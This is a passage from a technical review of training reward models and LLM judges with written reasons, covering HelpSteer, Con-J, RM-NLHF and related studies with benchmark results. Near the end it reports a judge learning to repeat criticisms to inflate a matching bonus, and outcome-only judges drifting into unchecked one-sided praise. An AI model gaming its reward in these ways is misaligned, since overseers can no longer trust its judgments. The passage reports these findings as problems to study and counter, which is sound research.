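Only the first step measures the effect of reasons, and it does so imperfectly. The annotators' sentences included words such as "slightly" and "much", so removing the sentences also removed information about how strong each preference was. The model trained on full reasons also had to write an explanation before giving its verdict, so a mistake in the explanation could lead it to the wrong answer.

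For the second step, Wang and colleagues suspect that choosing between two responses is harder because the model must in effect score each one and compare the scores. They point out that GPT-4o and the original Llama model, which also judged by comparing, scored only 86.7 and 84.0. These results fit the explanation, but neither model had trained on the HelpSteer2 data, which could also explain the low scores.

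Later results from NVIDIA suggest that writing before judging does not in itself make a reward model less accurate. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the HelpSteer2-Preference judgments. The generative model scored higher on both RM-Bench (81.7% against 77.3%) and JudgeBench (72.0% against 68.6%).

However, the generative model, unlike the scalar one, started from a language model already trained to reason at length. When the team trained generative models on their new HelpSteer3 data, one built on an ordinary Llama model got 53.4% on JudgeBench, close to guessing, while one built on the reasoning model got 75.1%. The Pairwise Justifier was also built on an ordinary Llama model, which may explain some of its weakness.

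### What RewardBench could not show

Even a clean comparison on RewardBench would measure only part of robustness. NVIDIA's best scalar model from the 2024 study scored 94.1 there, the highest of more than 140 reward models at the time. But on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, it was right 48.0% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

RewardBench's Reasoning category, where reasons appeared to do the most harm, also has a flaw. Wang, Zeng and colleagues explain that in its maths questions, the preferred responses put the final answer in a LaTeX box and the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could pick the winner from this formatting without checking any maths. The label-only model may have used this cue more than the model that had to write an explanation first. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason to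 be cautious about the six-point loss.

The most useful missing result is the Pairwise Justifier's accuracy on RM-Bench. If human reasons teach a model to rely less on length and formatting, the benefit should appear there when those features favour the wrong response. A model could score two points lower than another on RewardBench and still be more robust.

There is also no evidence on whether the Pairwise Justifier's judgments stay reliable when a language model is trained against it. Wang and colleagues instead trained a language model against their best scalar model. The language model's score on Arena Hard, which uses an AI judge to mark responses to difficult user prompts, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. Its responses on another test grew from about 1,730 characters to 2,200, but it also improved on a benchmark that corrects for length, so the extra text was probably not all padding. They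 considered the Pairwise Justifier unsuitable for this kind of training because it can need hundreds of tokens for each judgment, while a scalar model needs the equivalent of one. They thought it would be more useful for helping people make a final decision.

### HelpSteer3: more data and shorter reasons

HelpSteer3-Preference, released in March 2025, addressed most of the limits the 2024 team had named. It has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as the earlier dataset had before its ties were dropped. General requests make up 46% of them, code 22%, non-English requests 20%, and STEM 12%. More than 6,400 annotators took part. Those working on technical subjects needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed software engineering experience.

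The reasons were also more structured. Annotators explained each choice in one or two sentences, normally 10 to 50 words. They had to start by saying which response was better and by how much, and to avoid vague statements, lists and first-person remarks. The average length fell from 483 characters to 215. Nearly half of the reasons contained words associated with correctness, and 31% contained words associated with length or detail.

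Its makers did not train a reward model to imitate these reasons. Their scalar models learned from the choices and their strengths. Their generative models learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of

R = −100F − |ĥ₁ − h₁| − |ĥ₂ − h₂| − |ŝ − s|.

Here h₁ and h₂ are the annotators' helpfulness scores for the two responses, and s is their preference on a six-step scale. The letters with hats are the model's predictions, and F is 1 if the model breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. A model that is off by one point on one helpfulness score and by one step on the preference gets −2, whatever its critique contains. This is outcome-only training with three numbers to predict instead of a single label.

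The best of these generative models scored 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 82.4% and 73.7% for the best scalar models. The generative models developed their own critiques, so these gains are not evidence for or against using human reasons. Other researchers later used the HelpSteer3 reasons in reinforcement learning.

Differences between datasets can also have large effects on robustness. A scalar model trained on the multilingual pairs scored 80.0% on the hard part of RM-Bench, while one trained on all the English pairs scored 71.1%. When the correct response was short and the wrong one became longer, the English model's accuracy dropped from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's dropped only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Neither model used reasons, so an experiment on reasons has to keep the pairs and labels the same, or it may measure a difference in the data instead.

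#### A way to test contrast

The HelpSteer3 annotators also wrote 50 to 250 words explaining each response's helpfulness score, and were instructed not to mention the other response. The same people therefore wrote both contrastive reasons and separate critiques for the same pairs.

This comes close to filling the gap described in the first section. A developer could train one reward model on the contrastive reasons and another on the separate critiques, with the same labels and tasks for both. The critiques are much longer, so the developer would have to shorten them or otherwise match the amount of text. The annotators also saw both responses while writing, so a critique could reflect a comparison without mentioning it. Even so, the experiment could show whether a stated contrast helps a reward model more than an ordinary explanation.

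Researchers have found other uses for HelpSteer3's written feedback. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes models that give feedback on a draft response and edit it, which improves the answer without training a reward model. *RLBFF* (2025) converts the feedback into named principles, each marked as fulfilled or not, and trains reward models on those. This is one version of the added structure Wang and colleagues had in mind, but the model no longer has to reproduce what the annotator wrote.

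### Would more structure change the result?

There is better evidence that structure improves labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe how the company Skywork AI assembled 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million of them after checking. Before people judged a pair, a language model supplied five pieces of information:

- the type of task
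- whether the preference was objective
- how controversial it was
- which qualities a user would want in the response
- a guideline for judging that particular pair

Annotators used these to reach a verdict, and they also corrected them for the most carefully checked pairs. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could ask AI assistants for help, but remained responsible for the decision.

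Liu and colleagues tested the parts of this procedure separately. The same annotators judged three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. The team then trained a reward model on each set combined with the same starting data.

| What annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain over starting data |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The five pieces of information as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
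| The full procedure, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The stated criteria added 0.7 points to ordinary annotation, and the full procedure added another 2.1. The first gain is hard to distinguish from a difference between the sets of pairs, because reward models trained on the three sets before the test already differed by up to 0.6 points. The second gain is much larger, so being able to check an answer may matter more than having a list of things to look for.

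This experiment tests the first of the four routes into training, in which a reason or criterion changes the label. It does not test imitation, because the annotators received their criteria before choosing and did not have to write a reason, and the reward models learned from the labels alone with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The result supports more structured annotation, but does not show whether the Pairwise Justifier would have done better with more structured reasons.

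Skywork's main eight-billion-parameter model, trained on labels without written reasons, scored 86.5% on the hard part of RM-Bench, against 47.8% for NVIDIA's 2024 model in the same evaluation. This result challenges the claim that reward models need written reasons to resist stylistic shortcuts. The approach relied on a very large dataset, although fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human checking. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed criteria leave annotators less freedom and may miss minority preferences.

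They nevertheless see a basic flaw in current preference data. It contains two responses but no description of how they differ. Late in the project, they considered having language models describe the difference for each pair and prioritizing those pairs for annotation, but decided that this would cost too much for millions of pairs.

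## Training on reasons written by a model

Imitating human reasons lowered accuracy in NVIDIA's 2024 test, and human reasons also cost far more to collect than reasons written by a language model. Two early methods used model-written reasons instead. Both worked with seven-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024, which are small and old by current standards. One method trained a chatbot on the reasons, and the other trained a judge on its own right and wrong judgments.

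### Adding a reason to the DPO loss

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, started from ordinary preference pairs. They showed a language model the prompt and both responses, told it which response had won, and asked it to explain why. They then added this reason to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − γ log π(reason | prompt, chosen, rejected).

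The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, with r as DPO's implicit reward. The second term falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the written reason, given the two responses and which one was preferred. The constant γ sets how much weight the reason gets.

The formula comes from the rule that the probability of a label and a reason together is the probability of the label times the probability of the reason given that label. Taking logarithms gives the loss with γ = 1, but the main experiments used γ = 2.

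This loss does not make the model's preference depend on the reason, because the second term takes the winner as given. The two terms are connected only because they train the same network, so learning to explain why a direct answer won may change how the model answers. The trained model responds to users without writing a reason first.

Just and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on up to 12,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback. Mistral wrote the reasons. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with those of the starting model, a version of Mistral fine-tuned on the chosen responses. On Orca, plain DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% with 9,000 pairs. The version with reasons reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. It also won more than 60% of direct comparisons with the DPO model on both datasets.

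The gain depended on the model. Across six values of γ and two kinds of reason, the win rate against plain DPO on Orca was 60% to 66% for base Mistral and 55% to 62% for Mistral Instruct. For Zephyr, which had already had preference training, the win rate was 55% to 58% with one kind of reason and about 50% with the other.

### Better answers or shorter ones?

On Orca, the model trained with reasons wrote responses averaging 364 characters, compared with 2,021 for the model trained with plain DPO. On UltraFeedback, the averages were 1,299 and 2,066. These differences make the win rates harder to interpret, because GPT-4o judged which response was "more helpful, harmless, and concise", so a model could win more often just by writing less.

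The labels alone don't explain the length of either model's answers on Orca. The chosen responses in that dataset averaged 784 characters and the rejected ones 978, but plain DPO produced answers about twice as long as either, and the version with reasons produced answers less than half as long as the chosen responses. Just and colleagues observe that length drops sharply when the reasons mention conciseness, so the model trained on reasons may have picked up the reason-writing model's preference for short answers. But in one example, when a user asked for an article, it wrote one about as long as the DPO model's.

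Two other tests suggest a real improvement, though the first shows only a small one. On Orca, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, was 35.7% with reasons and 34.9% without. On UltraFeedback, it was 33.1% with reasons and 31.5% without. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which includes a score corrected for length, adding reasons raised win rates above plain DPO for both Mistral and Llama-3-8B. Average response length for the six models compared ranged from 1,627 to 1,899 characters, so brevity can't explain much of that gain.

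The team also trained models on deliberately damaged reasons. When they shuffled the reasons, so that each pair got one meant for another, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the originals. A model trained on reasons with reversed meanings won 10%. Bad reasons clearly do harm, but the team did not compare either model with plain DPO, so these figures can't show how much good reasons help. The model trained on shuffled reasons lost so often that the shuffled text probably damaged its ability to answer at all.

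General reasons, such as "clearer and more direct", worked faster than detailed ones that cited specifics from the responses. Just and colleagues suggest that general reasons are easier to learn because they repeat the same few qualities across many pairs. If so, much of the benefit may have come from a few repeated standards rather than from knowing what separated the responses in each pair. Nobody has tried the control of attaching the same sentence about clarity and brevity to every pair.

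### What the theorem shows

Just and colleagues also offer a theorem about why reasons should reduce the number of pairs a model needs. It concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on its training data and on new data. Let S be the prompt and two responses, Z the label, R the reason, θ the trained model's parameters and n the number of training examples. The two results are

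gap with reasons ≤ √( (2s²/n) × [I(θ; Z) + δ + η] )

gap without reasons ≤ √( (2s²/n) × [I(θ; Z) + I(θ; S | Z)] ).

Here s reflects how much the loss varies, I(θ; Z) is the information the parameters carry about the labels, and I(θ; S | Z) is the information they carry about the prompts and responses S beyond the labels. The number η limits how uncertain the reason remains once the label is known, and δ limits the information the parameters carry about S beyond the label and the reason. If δ + η is smaller than I(θ; S | Z), and I(θ; Z) is similar in both cases, the first bound is lower.

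A smaller upper bound of this kind doesn't guarantee a smaller error. If one method's gap is at most 0.3 and another's is at most 0.5, the true gaps could still be 0.25 and 0.10, which would make the second method better.

The theorem's assumption about η is also hard to reconcile with useful reasons, because it requires the label to almost determine the reason, and such a reason adds little to the label. But the label "A" can come with different reasons, such as "A gives the right date" or "A's code runs". If each label could come with 1,000 equally likely reasons, η would have to be at least 6.9 nats per pair, ten times the most information a two-way label can hold (0.69 nats).

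The theorem also differs from the experiments in that its model reads the reason before predicting the label, whereas the model in the experiments learns to write the reason and is given none when it answers a new prompt.

A second theorem measures how much a reason reveals about the label, which is greatest when the reason always supports the labelled winner. But the model writing the reasons already has the label, so it can support the winner every time without finding a real difference between the responses. In one of the team's examples, where the prompt asks about organs that secrete hormones, Mistral supports the same label with two reasons that can't both be right. Its general reason is that the rejected response goes into "excessive detail", while its detailed reason is that the same response doesn't say which hormones the kidneys secrete.

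Reasons written by a model reflect that model's knowledge and guesses. The annotator may have chosen for a different reason or clicked the wrong button, and the model would still have written a justification for the choice. These reasons may still be useful for training because they can draw out what the model being trained already associates with good answers. One team got similar results with reasons from Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-Mini.

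More recent work on image generation supports showing the preference label to the model that writes the reasons. *RationalRewards* (2026) compares training on reasons anchored to known preferences with ordinary imitation of a larger model, using the same amount of data, and credits its gains to the anchored reasons. This comparison tests whether knowing the winner helps the model write the reasons, but not whether those reasons match the annotator's.

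### Con-J: learning from right and wrong judgments

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, trained a judge called Con-J, short for "contrastive judgments". The contrast is between two judgments of the same pair, one that picks the labelled winner and one that doesn't. The training has three steps.

1. The starting model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, judges each pair eight times, writing a reason and then a verdict. On some pairs all eight verdicts agree, which leaves nothing to contrast. The team therefore also prompts it twice with a hint, once saying that the first response is better and once that the second is, and asks for a reason each time.

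2. A program compares the verdicts with the human label. Judgments that match become good examples, and those with a wrong or missing verdict become bad ones.

3. The model trains on pairs of good and bad judgments with the loss

loss = −log σ(r(good) − r(bad)) − α log π(good),

where r is DPO's implicit reward, now applied to a whole judgment. The last term rewards imitation of the good judgment. Its weight α is only one millionth, although removing it still lowered accuracy in maths from 85.0% to 81.3%.

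The filter never checks the reason, so a correct verdict with an unsound reason still counts as a good example. The hinted judgments have the same weakness as Just and colleagues' reasons, because the model has to defend a winner that someone else named.

The team used private datasets of about 120,000 pairs for creative writing and 50,000 each for maths and code. The table shows accuracy in percent.

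| Judge | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Trained only to imitate good judgments | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| Con-J without reasons | 72.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

Training by imitation barely improved on the untrained model, which fits the disappointing results of the Pairwise Justifier. Ye and colleagues point out that "answer 1 has logical errors, so 2 is better" and "answer 2 has logical errors, so 1 is better" can both be good judgments, for different pairs of answers. The two judgments share nearly all their words, so a model can learn the phrasing without learning when each applies. Training on the contrast between a good judgment and a bad one puts more weight on how the two differ.

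The written reasons, however, did not improve average accuracy. Con-J beat the scalar model by a statistically significant margin only in creative writing, where the version that gave a verdict without reasons did just as well.

### What the reasons did under biased data

The reasons made a difference when the team put shortcut features into the training data. The team took maths pairs in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong, then rewrote some of them. To create a length bias, GPT-4o listed the preferred answer's key points, and the team added the list to the end of that answer. To create a style bias, GPT-4o rewrote the preferred answer in everyday language and the other in formal mathematics. The team then tested the judges on pairs with the bias reversed, so that following the shortcut gave the wrong verdict.

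Con-J did better than the scalar model after training on biased data. It also did much better than its version without reasons once the biased share of the training data passed about 20% for style bias and 33% for length bias.

On unaltered test pairs, the two versions of Con-J had similar average accuracy, so a developer who looked only at the average would have seen no benefit from the reasons, but the two made different mistakes. When every training pair had the length bias, the version without reasons was right 83.0% of the time when the correct answer was longer and 47.1% when it wasn't. With reasons, the figures were 68.0% and 58.7%. The reasons cut the gap from 36 points to 9, mostly by making the judge less accurate when the correct answer was longer.

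This is the best evidence so far that written reasons can weaken a shortcut, because the version without reasons is a fairly close control. But the judge, not a human, wrote the reasons. Ye and colleagues think that writing a reason keeps the judge closer to what it learned before preference training. In one test of the style bias, the untrained model was already right on 85.6% of the pairs that Con-J judged correctly and the scalar model didn't, compared with 49.8% of the pairs where the scalar model did better. They warn that this effect could also make it harder to teach a model preferences that differ from its existing ones.

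Con-J's reasons also became more accurate with training, but slightly less consistent with its verdicts. Graduate students rated the reasons for 100 maths pairs. Average correctness rose from 2.95 out of 5 for the untrained model to 3.47 for Con-J, while consistency with the verdict fell from 2.91 to 2.87 out of 3. In one case, two answers to a problem about soldiers laying a line gave 700 and 475 metres a day. Con-J correctly picked 475, but its reason described both answers as accurate.

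A small follow-up suggests that filtering out poor reasons could help. A judge trained on 3,181 judgments whose reasons GPT-4o had rated highly reached 67.6% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for one trained on the same number with lower-rated reasons. But the two sets covered different problems, and those in the lower-rated set may have been harder to learn from regardless of how well the judgments were explained.

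### Critiques of one response at a time

Both methods used text written with the two responses side by side. Other researchers improved reward models with critiques that consider one response at a time, so a contrast isn't always necessary.

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had a language model critique each response without seeing the label or the other response. A scalar reward model then read the response and its critique and gave a score. With 5,000 training pairs, critiques from GPT-4-Turbo raised the reward model's average accuracy across RewardBench's four categories from 49.7% to 58.0% when it was built on Llama-2-7B, and from 56.5% to 68.0% when it was built on a 35-billion-parameter base model.

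The benefit nearly disappeared for Command R, which had already had preference training. GPT-4-Turbo's critiques raised its accuracy by less than a point, and critiques from five other models lowered it. The benefit of critiques from Command R+, a larger model, also shrank as the data grew, and was almost gone at 200,000 pairs. Extra text seems to help most when a model has little other preference data to learn from. Zephyr's weak results in Just and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern.

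Ye and colleagues estimate that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs, since a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4-Turbo's critiques beat one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. This estimate overstates how much the critiques helped training, because only the first model was also given GPT-4-Turbo's critiques of the test responses before scoring them.

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, removed the need for an outside critic at test time. Their reward model first learns to imitate critiques that Llama-3.1-405B wrote of single responses. It then writes its own critiques of the training responses and learns to score each response given its critique. This second stage combines the Bradley-Terry loss with a smaller term that preserves the model's ability to write critiques.

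This raised RewardBench accuracy over ordinary scalar models by 4.65 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter model. Arena Hard win rates with best-of-16 selection rose less, by 1.84 and 0.89 points. Llama-3.1-405B supplied the preference labels and critiques and also judged the win rates, so part of the gain may be closer agreement with that model.

The second stage was essential. When Ankner and colleagues trained the scoring on the larger model's critiques instead of the model's own, accuracy fell by 5.60 and 3.03 points, which erased the smaller model's entire gain. The model had learned to score using another model's critiques, but at test time it had only its own. The Pairwise Justifier had a similar mismatch, because it learned to give verdicts after human explanations and then had to rely on its own. This may partly explain why imitation did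 so poorly there.

### Does the contrast matter?

The results above can't be ranked against each other because they come from different models, datasets and tests, and the models that wrote the reasons had different inputs. In Just and colleagues' work, the model writing the reasons was given both responses and the label, while the synthetic critiques were written from one response without the label.

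*J4R* (2025) argues for comparing responses because the other response gives the judge something to anchor its assessment to. *CE-RM* (2026) suggests that a judge can get some of the same stability without a comparison. Its judge writes criteria from the prompt alone, then applies them to each response separately. This worked better than writing new criteria for each response, and the advantage grew with the number of responses per prompt. Part of the benefit of a comparison may therefore come from judging both responses by the same standard.

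The closest thing to a controlled test is in *J1*, where Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs in two formats. Both judges reasoned before answering, but one read both responses and gave a verdict, while the other read one response at a time and scored it from 0 to 10. Both were trained on outcomes only, and the second was rewarded when its two separate scores ranked the pair correctly.

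Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the single-response judge is more accurate when the comparing judge must be right in both orders. That requirement is harder on the comparing judge, though their standard also counts the single-response judge's ties as errors. The table shows a more even measure, calculated from their results, which averages the comparing judge's accuracy over the two orders and gives the single-response judge half credit for a tie. PPE Correctness uses questions with checkable answers.

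| Test and judge size | Comparing: right in both orders | Comparing: average of the orders | Single: ties count as wrong | Single: half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, 8B | 39.1% | 58.8% | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| PPE Correctness, 70B | 61.2% | 72.6% | 65.0% | 71.9% |
| JudgeBench, 8B | 42.0% | 57.3% | 57.7% | 61.7% |
| JudgeBench, 70B | 60.0% | 70.8% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

On the even measure, seeing the responses together gave no clear advantage in accuracy. The two formats were within a point of each other on PPE Correctness. On JudgeBench, the single-response judge did better at the smaller size and the comparing judge did better at the larger one, but JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so both differences could be due to chance.

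The changes of verdict still matter in training, even if they average out on a benchmark. The smaller comparing judge changed its verdict on 36.8% of PPE pairs when the order changed, and extra rewards for consistency only reduced this to 28.7%. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on image generation, notes that such a judge could give contradictory rewards for the same pair. It therefore uses pairwise labels to train the reward model but has the model score one image at a time during optimisation. This also takes fewer judgments, since scoring 16 responses takes 16, while comparing every pair takes 120.

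J1 does not isolate the effect of the contrastive reason, however. Its two judges read different inputs as well as writing different outputs, and the comparing judge's reasoning was longer, at about 500 tokens against 300 to 400. None of these studies ran a matched test of contrastive reasons against single-response critiques, like the one suggested for the HelpSteer3 data. Machine-written text would make that test fairly cheap. One model could write both kinds of text, once with the preference label and once without it, which would also separate the effect of the contrast from the effect of knowing which response won.

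## Rewarding a judge for finding the reasons humans gave

Con-J's training kept any critique that led to the right verdict, whether or not the critique was sound. In 2026, three teams added a check by comparing the judge's critiques with the reasons human annotators had written for the same pairs. They gave the judge a higher reward when the two agreed.

### How often a right verdict has a wrong reason

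Suppose a judge spots the real difference between two responses in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest. Half of its guesses will be right, so its accuracy is 80%, and a quarter of its correct verdicts (20 out of every 80) are guesses. If each question had 100 equally likely answers instead of two, guessing would add only 0.4 points of accuracy, and fewer than 1% of the correct answers would be guesses.

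For this reason, developers who train models on maths often remove multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues point out that developers can't rewrite a choice between two responses this way.

They measured the problem on HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's 2025 dataset. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each judge's critique with the human one, and counted a critique as unsound if its main arguments didn't match. By this measure, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts came with unsound critiques, as did 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from RM-R1, a specialised judge with seven billion parameters. On maths problems, correct answers rarely came with invalid working. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response on 82% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, so its figures are close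 to those of the imaginary judge above.

The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because a critique that found a real fault the annotator hadn't mentioned would also count as unsound. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### RM-NLHF: matching the main arguments

RM-NLHF, the method in that January 2026 paper, has the judge write eight critiques of each pair of responses, each ending in a verdict. GPT-5 mini then compares only the key arguments in each critique with those in the human one. A key argument is a reason strong enough to justify the choice by itself. If the human critique points out a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, only that error counts. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same response.

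The match score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's key arguments that match) with recall (the share of the human's key arguments that the judge found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The judge's reward is then

- −1 if the output breaks the required format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5

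where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose the annotator's only key argument is a fatal error. A judge that finds it and adds one other key argument has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67 and it earns the bonus. A judge that lists it with two others has an F1 of exactly 0.50 and gets no bonus. The rule therefore favours a judge that picks out the decisive argument over one that lists every argument it can think of.

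The bonus also lets the judge learn from easy pairs. Training makes a critique more likely when its reward is above the average for its group of eight. If all eight verdicts are right, outcome-only training rewards the critiques equally, so the judge learns nothing from the pair. With the bonus, critiques that include the human's reasons can still earn above-average rewards.

The evidence that the matching works comes from only 49 examples. Wang and colleagues labelled each critique by hand as correct or incorrect, then checked how often the match score agreed with their label. GPT-5 mini's scores agreed on 42 of the 49 when it compared key arguments and 38 when it compared every point. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreed on 45, but it cost more than seven times as much. With so few examples, GPT-5 mini's true accuracy when comparing key arguments could plausibly be between about 73% and 93%.

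#### Pairs without a human critique

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. The team used those pairs to train a model called MetaRM, which predicts the reward from the prompt, both responses and the judge's critique. On the remaining pairs, a right verdict earns either 1 or MetaRM's prediction, whichever is higher, and a wrong verdict still earns nothing.

In a smaller test, the team hid the human critiques for half of HelpSteer3. A judge trained with MetaRM did about as well as one trained with all the human critiques, provided MetaRM kept learning as the judge's writing changed. A MetaRM frozen at the start became less accurate during training. Giving the bonus on one half of the data and the plain outcome reward on the other did worse than outcome-only training throughout, which the team attributes to inconsistent rewards.

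#### Results

The 7B judge trained with RM-NLHF scored 0.4 to 3.2 points higher on all seven benchmarks than an otherwise identical judge trained without the bonus. The paper reports an average of 0.6481 for the RM-NLHF judge, but the seven scores it lists average 0.634. The judge without the bonus averaged 0.616, so the average gain is 1.9 points rather than the 3.2 implied by the reported average.

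The correction also weakens another of the paper's findings. Wang and colleagues report that giving the bonus even for wrong verdicts lowers accuracy substantially. That version averaged 0.628, so the loss after the correction is 0.6 points rather than 2.0.

The two judges differed more when the team used them for training. The team trained a 7B language model for 100 steps with each judge as the reward, then had four AI evaluators compare the two resulting models on Arena-Hard-v2.0. On average, the model trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%. Its lead was about 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the evaluator but only 5 or 6 with Qwen3-Max or Kimi K2.5. Its responses were also shorter than the other model's, so length doesn't explain its lead.

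Best-of-N selection gives clearer evidence on code, because a program can check the answers. The untrained 7B language model solved 77.1% of the problems in HumanEval+. When the outcome-only judge picked the best of several attempts, the success rate fell slightly as the number of attempts grew, to 75.0% with eight. With RM-NLHF as the judge, it rose to 86.0%. The test has only 164 problems, so the fall is three or four problems, but the gap between the judges is about 18. Both judges helped on maths problems, where RM-NLHF's advantage with eight attempts was only 1.6 points.

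The team also tested the critiques separately from the verdicts. Each judge criticised the same two responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then edited the responses, with instructions to change only what the critique mentioned. Edits based on RM-NLHF's critiques solved 87.2% of the coding problems, compared with 82.3% for edits based on the outcome-only judge's critiques.

Training can over-optimise a bonus for matching human reasons. When the team used recall alone as the match score, the judge produced so many criticisms that some matched, and its benchmark accuracy fell. With F1, it began repeating the same criticism after long training. The bonus kept rising while the verdicts got worse. To counter this, the team had GPT-5 mini give zero to any critique that repeated itself.

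### Matching reasons point by point

In February, another Alibaba team published a stricter version in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-5 split each human reason in HelpSteer3 into single points, keeping claims tied to evidence in the responses and dropping repetition and vague remarks. The judge also lists its reasons as separate points, with the most important first.

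A language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how well each of the judge's points matches each human point. A program picks the set of matches with the highest total score, using each point at most once so that one broad remark can't count for several human points. The team uses "rationale consistency" to mean the share of human points that the judge recovers.

One of their examples is a request for ads for a product called Tips, about playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". The annotator preferred response B and made four points:

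- A leaves out the name "Tips", and B includes it.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit an ad.
- A goes over 100 characters, and B doesn't.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both picked B. o3-mini's reasons included that B labels its ads "Under 100 Characters", uses emoji and separates its options clearly. None of its reasons matches a human point, so it scores 0 out of 4. It accepted B's label without checking the length of either response. The larger o3 found the missing name, the broken limit and B's omission, so it scores 3 out of 4. B's omission counts against the response o3 chose, and contrastive reasons often leave out such points.

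Even this human list is open to dispute. Three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters, but only because of their hashtags, and the user never said whether the limit was in characters or words.

#### The product reward

In training, the reward is

R = C × AP,

where C is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. AP is average precision, a score that is higher when the matching points come early in the list. For each matching point, the program divides the number of matches so far by the point's position in the list. It adds up these fractions and divides by the number of human points.

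If o3's three matching points came first, its AP would be (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3) / 4 = 0.75. If two unmatched points came before them, it would be (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 ≈ 0.36. In the ad example, o3-mini would get nothing, the same as for a wrong verdict. RM-NLHF is more lenient because it always gives a right verdict at least 1. When the team rewarded reasons alone, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

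Wang and colleagues trained judges of two sizes on HelpSteer3, once with this reward and once with a reward for the outcome alone, keeping everything else the same. They then used the two larger judges to train a language model. The table shows the results in percent, with the language model's Arena Hard v2 scores in the last two rows.

| Test | Outcome only | With human reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, 14B judge | 83.6 | 86.7 |
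| RM-Bench, 30B judge | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench, 14B judge | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| JudgeBench, 30B judge | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Language model: hard prompts | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Language model: creative writing | 62.0 | 69.1 |

The JudgeBench gains matter most here because JudgeBench labels are based on objective correctness, so a judge that had only learned to sound like an annotator would have no advantage. The smaller judge got about 32 more of the 350 pairs right, and the larger about 22 more.

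On RM-Bench, the larger judge improved in chat (68.7% to 74.9%) and code (81.3% to 84.4%), but not in maths or safety. These scores average over the easy, normal and hard comparisons, so they don't show how much of the gain came from pairs where style favoured the wrong response.

The language model's gain exceeds the margin of error in creative writing but not on hard prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain small requirements, such as a word limit or a required story element, and that a judge trained only on outcomes can skip checking them.

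### How reasons decay under outcome-only training

The same study measured how each kind of training affects a judge's reasons. DeepSeek-R1 matched the reasons with points humans had made, and also flagged reasons in which the judge praised one response without comparing it with the other.

| | Before training | Outcome only | With human reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human points matched, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
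| Human points matched, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Reasons with one-sided praise | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

During training, the two judges earned almost the same reward for their verdicts, but the outcome-only judge's reasons got worse, and it then did less well on new benchmarks. In the treaty example in the first section, two rewards likewise fit the training labels equally well but differ on new pairs.

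After outcome-only training, most of the judge's reasons were one-sided praise, the opposite of a contrastive reason. Wang and colleagues think the judge stops checking carefully because checking takes effort and hardly affects the reward.

RM-NLHF's developers saw a similar pattern in their judges' vocabulary. The outcome-only judge relied on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the judge trained on human critiques used "incorrect" and "unusable" more often. Across the same validation set, the outcome-only judge used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, while the critique-trained judge used 4,436.

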